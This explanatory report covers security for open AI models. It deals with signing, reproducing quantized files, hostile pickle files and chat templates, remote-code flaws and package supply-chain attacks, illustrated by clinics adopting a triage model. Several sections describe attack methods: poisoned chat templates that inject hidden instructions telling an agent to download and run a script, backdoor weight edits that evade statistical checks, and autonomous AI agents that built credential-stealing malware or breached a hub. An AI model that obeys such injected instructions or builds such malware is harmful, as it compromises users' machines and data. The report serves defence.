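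A publisher may knowingly sign a model with a backdoor, carelessly sign one that doesn't work, or unknowingly sign one that an intruder has altered. Google says that signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the systems used for training. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could change the model in between.

A publisher could cover more of the model's history by signing a record of each step. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a system that signs a record of every change to a model, from data preparation to deployment. The steps run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that can sign a statement about what ran there. Someone checking the records can then detect a missing or out-of-order step, or an unauthorised operator. The researchers tested a prototype on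 the fine-tuning of two language models.

With Atlas, an adopter would have to trust fewer parties. Spoczynski and colleagues treat hubs, cloud providers and model developers as possible attackers, but they assume that the hardware works and that whoever maintains the records is honest. Even if both assumptions hold, an accurate record of training on poisoned data would not reveal that the data was poisoned.

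### Who signs models today

The chipmaker NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can check the signatures against NVIDIA's certificate. The signature on NVIDIA's version of Meta's Llama 3.1 can confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but it is no evidence of what Meta released. Most users probably never check, since *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that models still have to be verified manually at download.

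Progress at Kaggle, Google's data science hub, is harder to judge because OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In this design, the hub automatically signs each model at upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, but anyone who steals an uploader's login can also get a valid signature.

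Hugging Face appears to be further behind. Sigstore named it only as a place where developers could integrate the signing library. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* reports that Hugging Face has since begun to add security mechanisms, but an adopter should still expect a model there to have no signature unless its publisher has supplied one.

### The quantization gap

Signing every file correctly may not protect the people who run the model, because the developer signs the full weights and many users run a quantized copy made by somebody else. Liu and Tsai (2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*) investigated whether an outsider could confirm that such a copy came from the original weights and nothing else.

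A good way to check ordinary software is for an independent party to build it again from the same source and see whether the result is identical, bit for bit. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass this test. Liu and Tsai looked for the information needed to do the same with quantized models in the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. They excluded two that had no weight files, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for such a check.

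The missing information was mainly about the software that made the copy. The GGUF format has no field for the compiler, the type of processor or the settings used to build the quantization program, and only 19 model cards named the program's release. The source weights and any calibration data were easier to find, and an outsider could obtain both for up to 148 of the repositories. The result of zero out of 198 therefore reflects poor records, and Liu and Tsai showed that some of the files could still be rebuilt by trial and error.

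They chose four repositories from one publisher that discloses more than most, and tried to rebuild a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only the information on the cards, they reproduced one of the eight files. They then supplied two settings that the cards had omitted:

- **The recipe for each part of the model.** A card may give only the name of a standard 4-bit format, although the publisher kept some parts at higher precision. The file itself records these choices.
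- **How the program rounds.** Some processors can multiply and add in one operation, which rounds once instead of twice. GGUF files store weights in small blocks, each with a scale that converts the stored codes back into approximate weights. A tiny rounding difference can change which scale the program picks, and then the stored codes change as well.

With both settings, Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of the eight files exactly on an ordinary PC processor and five on an ARM processor. In two of the three ARM failures, the bytes differed but represented the same numbers. The file that failed on both machines came from an older release of the program, whose output also depended on the processor's instruction set.

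Publishers could easily fix much of this. In a test with one model, switching off the combined operation gave identical files on both types of processor in all four formats tested, with no measurable loss of quality. The developers of llama.cpp, the program that made these copies, had not adopted this change as of September 2026. Publishers would also have to release their calibration data, known as an importance matrix, which guides where the program rounds most carefully. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file.

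If the person who quantizes a model signs the copy, the signature identifies them but doesn't connect the copy to the original. Someone who adds a backdoor while quantizing the model can sign the result too. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the copy, because quantizing changes the file and therefore its hash. To link the copy to the original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get the same file.

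An approximate match is not enough to rule out tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, honest rebuilds differed by small amounts, while random tampering usually changed each affected weight by much more. A statistical check could detect random tampering once it reached about 0.2% of the weights, which left room for about two million hidden edits in a 1.5-billion-weight model. A targeted attack needed far fewer edits. With small changes to the weights for a single word, the researchers got the model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks caught it.

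Checking a random sample doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker has altered *m* of a file's *N* blocks and a verifier rebuilds *k* of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* blocks from *a*. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. To have a 95% chance of catching 100 altered blocks, the verifier must rebuild about 810,000. If only one block has changed, the exact formula reduces to *k*/*N*, and the verifier must rebuild 95% of the file.

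Liu and Tsai therefore recommend that whoever makes a copy sign a list of everything that went into it, so that independent parties can rebuild it and publish whether their results match. Their evidence comes from a handful of models and a single quantization program, so other tools may behave differently. A matching rebuild also doesn't rule out harmful behaviour, because an attacker can prepare the original weights so that such behaviour appears only after quantization. The rebuild would reproduce it exactly, so finding it requires tests of the model itself.

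### The clinics' file

The 20 clinics plan to use a quantized copy made by a third party. They first check whether the fine-tuner's page links to that party's account, then record the full repository name, the revision identifier and the SHA-256 hash of every file. One person downloads the files to a central server, and all the clinics install from there. If each clinic fetched the model by name on a different day, they might run different files, and a test at one clinic would no longer apply to the rest. Each machine checks the hashes before it loads the model.

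The clinics will probably find no signature. Few publishers sign their models, so a missing signature is not a reason for suspicion. If the clinics do find one, they can use it to confirm that a later update comes from the same party, but it won't show that the copy is faithful to the fine-tuned model.

The clinics would still do better to make their own copy from the fine-tuner's published weights. They can pin those weights, verify any signature from the fine-tuner and quantize the weights on their own machine. They should keep the importance matrix, if they use one, and record the program's release, the compiler settings and the recipe, so that they or an auditor can rebuild the file later. The new copy needs its own accuracy tests.

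If the clinics have to use the third party's copy, they can try to rebuild it from the published weights. An exact match shows that the copy's maker added nothing during quantization. A mismatch is inconclusive, because an unrecorded compiler setting could have caused it. Without the fine-tuner's weights, the clinics cannot try this, and they must treat the copy's maker as someone who could have altered the model.

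## Opening a model file without running hostile code

A model file that matches its publisher's hash can still run harmful code when someone loads it. Downloading a model only copies it to disk. Loading it is riskier because the software that reads the file may also carry out instructions from whoever made it. Those instructions may be in the weights file, in code stored beside it, or in the template that formats each prompt.

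### What each file format can run

Pickle is Python's built-in method of saving objects, and many models still use it. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a model, which Python carries out in order. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these instructions import a function by name from the software on the machine, and others call that function with values from the file. An ordinary model file imports and calls functions that rebuild blocks of weights, but a hostile file imports the function that passes commands to the operating system and calls it with a command the attacker chose. Python runs both files in the same way unless something restricts it.

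A hostile pickle file can do harm even if it doesn't work as a model. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two files in which the attacker's instructions came before a deliberate error. The instructions gave the attacker remote control of the machine before Python reached the error.

Safetensors avoids this problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. GGUF also stores data, but Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that a GGUF file can include system instructions and a chat template, a short script that assembles each conversation into the text the model reads.

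| Format | What it can run | What it cannot run | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Any Python function on the machine | Functions that a restricted loader blocks | Users switch off the restriction to open an honest model |
| Safetensors | Nothing | Program code | Code, settings and templates in the repository's other files |
| GGUF | Its chat template, at every prompt | Other code, if the engine confines the template to handling text | Hidden instructions in the template |

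A template normally adds markers that show who wrote each message, but a poisoned one can also add an instruction that the user never sees. If the template in the clinics' copy contained an instruction to treat every message about chest pain as routine, the flags would be wrong even though the weights were intact and no malware ran.

Even a safer format can be exploited if the software that reads it has a flaw. *Bleeding Llama* describes a flaw, fixed in Ollama 0.17.1, that let a crafted GGUF file expose the contents of the program's memory. The machine-learning library Keras has its own format with a safe mode. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2025 researchers disclosed a way to run code through that format with safe mode on.

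An adopter cannot simply treat every pickle file as suspicious. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Restricted loaders partly address the risk by letting a pickle file call only approved functions, but one of them, PickleBall, refused to open 51 of 252 harmless models in its developers' own tests.

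### Code that comes with the model

Some models have designs that the standard libraries don't include, so their publishers upload Python files that define them. A configuration file in the repository points the loading library to that code. In Hugging Face's libraries, the trust_remote_code setting controls whether the code runs. Setting it to True gives a stranger's code the same access to the machine as the program that loads the model. The library should block the code if the setting is False or left out.

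In Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio, the block could fail. Researchers at the security company Zafran found that the library checked a repository at one moment and loaded it at another. It first fetched the configuration file and looked there for custom code. It then made a second request for the model's files and loaded what arrived without repeating the check. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine describe several ways to exploit this:

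- When a user asked for no custom code, the library turned the empty value into the filename None.py. The check overlooked a file of that name, but the loader ran it.
- An attacker could change the configuration file between the two requests, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in Zafran's tests.
- Another variant avoided the check entirely when the library loaded a copy already on the disk.

The 0.3-second gap between the two requests occurs only when a machine first downloads a model, but an attacker doesn't need to target a particular machine. If a popular repository has one first-time download every second, ten brief changes to the configuration will catch about three of them on average. Pinning a full revision identifier should defeat this variant, because both requests then fetch the same saved state. It doesn't protect against a None.py file already in that revision.

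Hugging Face fixed these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026 by moving the check to the point where the code loads. Zafran published the details almost three months later, so users who had kept the library up to date already had the fix. Zafran also found a similar flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models. In June, *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had described a Transformers flaw that let code run with trust_remote_code set to False. The setting therefore protects users only if their version of the library enforces it correctly.

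In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own servers through a dataset that included loading code and a template hidden in its configuration, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026).

### Two discoveries in November 2026

On 24 November the security company JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report on malicious models that an AI agent had built. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent, ARTEX, uploaded a fake Llama model containing a credential-stealing program. The program could start through custom Python code, either of two pickle files, or a chat template written to escape its sandbox, the restricted environment in which a template should run. It collected passwords and access keys from the machine and posted them to the attacker's Hugging Face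 repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine where it had been made and published the agent's own keys.

The current default settings in PyTorch and Transformers would have blocked all three routes. PyTorch, the library that opens most pickle-based language models, has restricted pickle files by default since version 2.6. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox and keeps trust_remote_code off unless the user turns it on. However, some inference servers process templates without a sandbox, and those would have run the hostile template.

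Five hours later the same account published a second model with custom code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because it contained no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim.

Three days after JFrog's report, the research group malspark published Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face as *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), the scan covered 3,273,389 repositories, examined 572,184 chat templates without running them, and traced the five malicious GGUF models, which together had 2,428 downloads, to two accounts.

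In the two models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, the templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker added the hostile instruction. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would have had the hidden program on disk but no instruction to start it. The other three models contained no program. When a message contained "What is", their templates added a fake system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script.

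The word "victims" in malspark's title is too strong, because loading these files alone infected nobody. The user also had to paste the model's suggested command into a terminal or have given an agent permission to run commands. 黃 reports in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬* that the models were downloaded 2,807 times before Hugging Face removed them, but that number doesn't measure infections. 黃 adds that a poisoned template would also work with safetensors models, because they keep their templates in separate files.

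### How well scanners work

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the five GGUF models. Most model scanners look instead at the functions a pickle file would import, which they list by reading the file without running it. ModelScan mainly checks these against a list of dangerous functions. Fickling accepts only functions on a list of safe ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two approaches.

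Qin and colleagues tested all three and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. DITTO simulates the pickle instructions without making the risky calls. It keeps the steps that involve unapproved functions and asks a language model whether they look like a normal part of rebuilding the model or an attack.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
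|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner couldn't read, which makes the older tools look more accurate than they are. Seven of the malicious models had unusual packaging that none of the three scanners could open. If those count as misses, PickleScan missed at least 7 of the 92, or 7.6%. A user should treat a scanner error as a failed check.

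The false alarms mostly come from judging a function by its name. Many harmless image-recognition models use a Python function called getattr to fetch part of the network, but an attacker can use the same function to reach something dangerous. DITTO does better because it checks what the file does with the function.

DITTO's results call for some caution because its developers also assembled the test. It missed none of the 92 malicious files, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 3.2%, at 95% confidence. With a different language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92, although these were demonstrations that did no real harm. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but one attempt is weak evidence.

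Scanners also take time to check a new upload. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake language model that people downloaded 108 times in three days. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished. The repository's only payload was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file, far too small to hold a language model, so anyone who checked the file size could have spotted the fake.

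Digregorio and colleagues monitor the machine while the model loads and runs, instead of reading the file. Software that loads a model must read files and fill memory, but it has little reason to start other programs or contact a server. Their tool records what the software asks the operating system to do and reports anything outside the expected set. They observed no false alarms and no misses across 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 334 models from an earlier study and 31 demonstration attacks. If the Hugging Face models were independent and harmless, the tool's actual rate of false alarms is probably below 0.004%.

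Running a model and watching for harm to the machine works with any file format and can detect attacks that nobody has seen before. The test should run on an isolated machine, and it detects only what happens during the test. It would miss a poisoned template that made the model print a dangerous command, because printing the command does not itself harm the machine.

### What a flag means

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious repository and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean ones. In a scan the size of malspark's, with five malicious repositories, the number of false alarms would be

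0.001 × (3,273,389 − 5) ≈ 3,270

Someone would have to investigate all of these to find the five, and each flag would have about a 0.15% chance of being right. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.004% would produce about 130 false alarms. A hub cannot delete thousands of harmless models on such evidence. An adopter with one flagged file has an easier decision, because it can often choose another model with little trouble.

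Published counts of malicious models differ enormously, partly because some researchers count suspicious code and others try to establish intent. In January 2024 the security company Protect AI reported 3,354 models with malicious code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe (Axios, *New tool will scan AI models for malware*, 2024). Weeks later JFrog reported roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions, but considered only 10 of them truly malicious (l33tdawg, *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, 2024). Most of the others appeared to be harmless demonstrations. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found that none were malicious.

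The scans also differ in what they cover and when. Malspark's count of five covers only GGUF models that were online in late November 2026, so it leaves out malicious pickle files and anything Hugging Face had already removed. Another campaign that month created 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages and 201 model repositories to lure people to fake game cheats, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Some of those repositories were empty, so they might be counted as malicious repositories but would not be counted as malicious model files.

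The same caution applies to the largest study of what happens to models after someone flags them. Nguyen and colleagues took 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026 and searched public code on GitHub for their exact names. They found the names of 3,757 models (22.1%) in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories.

To see how developers used these models, Nguyen and colleagues selected 1,156 non-test Python files, traced how each model's name passed through the program, and used an algorithm to extract recurring patterns. Some programs gave the name directly to a loading function. Others passed it through a variable, a helper function or a condition. None of the patterns included a provenance or hash check. The conditions only decided things like which model to load or whether to download one again. The researchers also identified 554 places where a program appeared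 to load a flagged model unsafely, and in 553 of them the loading method matched the weakness the database had reported. In 48 places, the developer had switched trust_remote_code on.

These figures measure exposure, and they probably overstate the danger. The name that appeared most often belongs to a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automated tests. The flagged model with the most descendants was Ultralytics/YOLO11, which detects objects in images. Qin and colleagues examined a file from that repository that all three older scanners had flagged for using getattr, and found that it used getattr only to fetch a normal part of the network. Some of the 554 places also count as unsafe because the developer didn't request PyTorch's restriction, which newer versions apply by default. The absence of provenance checks is a more reliable finding, because it holds whether or not the flags were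 right.

### Loading the clinics' model

The 20 clinics can avoid most of these problems with a careful loading procedure:

1. **Choose a safe format.** They take the fine-tuner's weights as safetensors and make their own GGUF copy. If the fine-tuner offers only pickle, they ask for safetensors or look for another model.
2. **Update the loader.** They install current versions of the library and the inference engine, check both for reported flaws, and record the versions.
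3. **Keep remote code off.** They leave trust_remote_code at False and look through the repository for unexpected Python files. A fine-tuned version of a common language model should not need any. If this one does, someone qualified has to read all the code first.
4. **Read the template.** They compare it with the one the base model's developer published and ask about any difference. They then give the engine the reviewed template as a separate file, so that it ignores the one inside the GGUF file.
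5. **Scan the files.** They reject anything that a scanner flags or cannot read, unless someone can explain the result.
6. **Load the model on an isolated machine.** They download the files elsewhere and copy them to a machine with no patient records, passwords, access keys or network connection.

Blocking unfamiliar websites would not be enough at the last step, because the program that JFrog found sent its stolen data to Hugging Face. The clinics should also set Transformers to use local files only. Checkmarx shows that the library may otherwise wrongly treat a folder path as a repository name and try to download a stranger's model. While the model loads and answers some invented messages, a technician watches for attempts to start other programs or open a connection. The clinics reject the model if they see any such attempt. Otherwise, they still have to test the weights for backdoors.

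The machine has to receive patients' messages in daily use, so it cannot stay completely isolated. The clinics can limit its connections to their own messaging system and give the model no tools for running commands. The surrounding software should accept only two answers from the model, "urgent" and "not urgent", and send anything else to a nurse as an error without displaying the model's text. If a poisoned template then made the model print a command, staff would not see it and so would not paste it into a terminal.

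## Choosing and controlling the software packages around the model

Even if a model file is safe to load, the software that loads it may be unsafe. A developer usually installs a few packages by name, such as an inference engine and a web server. Each has dependencies, and those have dependencies of their own. Suppose an application names 12 packages, each of them needs eight others, and each of those needs two more. If none overlap, the total is 12 + 96 + 192 = 300. Real packages share many dependencies, which lowers the number, but the developer has chosen only 12 and may never have heard of most of the rest. Any of these packages can usually do whatever the application can do on that machine.

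Packages that route requests to models are especially attractive to attackers. LiteLLM, an open-source Python package, lets an application use models from many companies through one interface, so it needs an access key for each company. The security company Socket warns that LiteLLM may also run alongside cloud credentials and database passwords, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Socket puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week. Many users get LiteLLM without choosing it, because another package needs it. Willison (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 2,337 packages that depend on it.

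### The attack of March 2026

Attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that its developers used to check their own software:

1. In late February, attackers stole an access token from Trivy's developers by exploiting a badly configured automated workflow, according to the security company Akamai.
2. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP released a poisoned version of Trivy. Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the group also altered 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in automated builds.
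3. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, which exposed the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.
4. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's build system.
5. The malware collected passwords and access keys and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM's developers did not own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the malware could act even if no program used LiteLLM.

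Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine, so its figures are the most reliable.

LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installs a minute, or 258,000 in that time. The malicious downloads were about 46% of that number, so PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installs fetched whatever version was newest.

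Warnings were slow to spread. The first report, from the company FutureSearch, reached PyPI after 1 hour and 19 minutes. The company's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI* (2026) reports that the owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub and that hundreds of bots flooded it with spam. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

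### The key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM moved its releases to a new build system with isolated environments and began signing its container images, which bundle the program with the software it needs. In October, attackers got in using a key that the company had already marked for cancellation.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's investigation. On 27 May, a configuration file in a public LiteLLM repository exposed the master key to an internal service. Staff quickly removed the file but didn't revoke the key. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to steal a GitHub token that gave control over all the company's repositories, and then stole the tokens of two engineers.

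On 21 October, the attacker changed the release system to build from Berri-AI/litellm, an imitation of the real BerriAI/litellm, and released version 1.107.0. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it.

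PyPI quarantined the version after 1 hour and 44 minutes. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a valid signature was no protection. Anyone who had installed the package had to remove it and replace every key the malware could have read.

The danger depended heavily on how often a user fetched the newest version. The malicious releases of March and October were on PyPI for a combined 4 hours and 16 minutes. Someone who installed the newest version at 12 random moments in a year would have had about a 0.6% chance of getting one of them:

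12 × 4.27 hours / 8,760 hours ≈ 0.006

An automated system that fetched the newest version every hour would have installed malware both times.

### What a build attestation can show

Attestations, or signed build records, vary in how hard they are to forge. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a framework that grades the protection behind them:

- **Build Level 1:** the publisher provides a record, which may be easy to forge.
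- **Build Level 2:** a hosted build service produces and signs the record.
- **Build Level 3:** the service also isolates builds, so that one cannot alter another or reach the signing keys.

Level 2 protects against an impostor who uploads a package under a familiar name but cannot produce a record from the genuine repository. The user has to check the record's contents as well as its signature. In the October attack, the build record for LiteLLM's container image named the imitation repository, according to Help Net Security. Anyone who compared that name with the real one could have rejected the image.

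### The TanStack attack

Comparing names would not have helped in May 2026, when attackers hijacked the genuine release workflow of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages for building web applications. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) explains how the attack worked:

1. On 11 May, an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code on GitHub. An automated check ran the proposed code before anyone had approved it.
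2. The code placed malicious files in a cache, a store of files that builds reuse to save time. The attacker then withdrew the proposal, but the files stayed.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's code.
4. The code took a short-lived publishing token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages to npm, the main JavaScript registry.

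InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The build's tests had failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but by then the malware could publish without it. An outside researcher posted a warning about half an hour after the first upload.

The malware was also a worm. It stole credentials and looked for other packages each victim maintained, so it could add itself to them. It reached more than 170 packages, including ones from the AI company Mistral. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also a victim.

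SLSA (2026) corrects several reports that the malicious packages carried valid SLSA Level 3 attestations. The signatures were valid, and the records correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and build service. But npm's built-in attestations meet only Level 2, and the build platform did not meet Level 3 because it let one build poison another's cache and let the build's code reach the publishing token. A Level 3 platform would have blocked this route of attack.

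Even a Level 3 attestation shows only which pipeline built a package and from what, not whether someone had hijacked the pipeline. If an attacker gets malicious code into the official repository, a well-isolated service will still build it and sign an accurate record. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification adds a Source Track, which covers how a project controls changes to its code, including whether the required reviews took place.

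SLSA suggests two further checks that could have exposed the TanStack packages. An alert for packages published by a failed workflow could have caught them within minutes. An independent party could also have rebuilt the packages on a clean system and found that the results differed from the published versions.

### Packages that coding models invent

An attacker can also get malware installed without breaking into an existing project. Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and anyone can register most of those names. In a tactic known as slopsquatting, an attacker publishes malware under one of them and waits for a developer to follow the recommendation.

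In a study for the 2025 USENIX Security conference, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They gave 16 models programming questions, some from the website Stack Overflow and some written by a language model, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, and open models invented 21.7%. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names, and 81% of those names were each invented by only one model.

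Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model, was 4.8%. Churilov's earlier results were about a fifth higher, mainly because they counted some correct code as invented. This can happen because the name used to import a Python package can differ from the name used to install it. The older study may have made some of the same mistakes, so the two sets of figures are not perfectly comparable.

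Small models that run on an organisation's own machines can do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models retrieved information about packages reduced the share to 11.5%.

Attackers have so far registered few of the invented names. Of the 2,282 that Churilov examined, 25 (1.1%) had appeared in a registry within about six months, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. The low rate is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can pick the names that models suggest most often. All five models invented the same 104 names, although the registries block outsiders from using some of them.

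A package can exist on PyPI and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that half of the suspicious package names suggested by local coding models already belonged to low-quality lookalikes there. Developers should follow the installation instructions in the real project's documentation instead of trusting a name because the installer accepts it.

### Which controls would have stopped the March attack

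Suppose a team's server rebuilds its application at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, while the malicious versions of LiteLLM are available. Without any controls, the server installs the newest version and the malware steals its keys. The table shows what would happen with each control on its own.

| Control | Result at 11:00 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versions locked with hashes the day before | The server installs the earlier, clean version | Someone must review and test every update |
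| Three-day waiting period | The server installs the earlier, clean version | Security fixes arrive late unless someone makes an exception |
| Internal mirror with manual approval | The server installs the earlier, clean version | The team must run the mirror and approve packages |
| Outgoing traffic limited to approved addresses | The malware runs but cannot send the keys to its server | The team must maintain the list, and omissions break the application |
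| Short-lived credentials | The malware steals keys that soon expire | Automatic renewal takes work to set up and can fail |

A lock file lists the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" does not create one, because it records versions without hashes. Locking also doesn't protect a team that locks a version that is already malicious. If the team had created its lock file at 11:00, the file would have recorded the malware's hash and continued to specify the malicious version.

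An internal mirror is a private copy of the packages that a team has approved. A mirror that automatically copied new releases would have supplied the malware too, and might have kept supplying it after PyPI removed it. For a small team, a lock file and a saved copy of the finished application provide much of the same protection with less work.

Limiting outgoing traffic reduces the damage but doesn't keep the malware off the machine. The team needs a list of permitted addresses, because a list of known bad ones would probably not have included models.litellm.cloud that morning. Even a list of permitted addresses wouldn't stop malware that sent its data through a permitted service.

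Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM more than its users. After the attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers, a system PyPI recommends that gives a build a new short-lived token for each release. Had LiteLLM adopted it earlier, a token stolen from a previous build would have expired before the attackers could use it days later. But the TanStack attackers stole a short-lived token and used it immediately, so this control works best with isolated builds.

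For most teams, the most efficient combination is a lock file, a waiting period and restricted outgoing traffic. The lock file and waiting period make a team unlikely to install a malicious release, and restricting outgoing traffic limits the damage if it does. Attestations are worth checking when a publisher supplies them, but checking would probably not have helped in March, because LiteLLM had not yet adopted the PyPI system that produces them.

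### Waiting without missing urgent fixes

The Python installers pip and uv can ignore releases newer than a chosen age, such as three days. A three-day wait would have protected users from both LiteLLM attacks and from the malicious releases of Telnyx, another Python package that TeamPCP attacked in March. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx releases after 3 hours and 42 minutes, so even a one-day wait would have blocked them. However, people noticed these attacks quickly, and quieter malware could go undetected for longer than three days. TanStack's developers say they were lucky that their attacker's code broke the tests, because a more careful attacker might have stayed hidden for hours longer.

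If everyone waited, fewer users would discover malware by running into it. That is a small loss, because security researchers regularly scan PyPI for malware and can examine a release without using it in a real application.

Delaying security fixes is a bigger problem. After the March malware attack, LiteLLM told users that version 1.82.6 was safe to use. The following month it fixed a serious flaw in how its server checked access keys. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including 1.82.6. LiteLLM (2026) warns that a public fix can show attackers how to exploit a flaw before users have upgraded, so it plans to distribute fixes for the worst flaws privately first.

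A waiting period for new package releases should allow exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose package updates, skip the wait for these fixes by default. This is sensible, but an attacker might disguise malware as an urgent fix. Before skipping the wait, someone should confirm the flaw through a source other than the release itself, such as an independent security advisory, and check whether it affects the team's setup. The team can then exempt only that version from the waiting period.

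Fixes for many flaws can wait three days. The most serious flaw that LiteLLM 1.83.0 fixed affected only users who had turned on an optional login method, so waiting posed little risk to everyone else. But if attackers can reach the flawed software from the internet, the team should install the confirmed fix immediately or take the server offline until it can.

### The clinics' packages

The 20 clinics run one model on their own machines, so they don't need a package that routes requests to other companies. They lose nothing by leaving it out, and doing so removes all of its dependencies. LiteLLM avoided the May worm in a similar way, because it contacted Mistral's service directly instead of installing Mistral's package.

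The clinics list the remaining packages and ask why each one is there. If a coding model helped write the software, a developer checks every package it suggested against the real project's documentation. The clinics then create a lock file with hashes and set a three-day waiting period. One technician builds the application on a central machine that holds no patient records, and all 20 clinics install that build, so they don't need a full internal mirror.

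The finished system needs only one credential, for the clinics' messaging system. The credential should expire quickly and allow the software only to read new messages and flag them. If malware gets in anyway, it will find no keys to other services, and the limits on outgoing traffic will make it harder to send patients' messages elsewhere.

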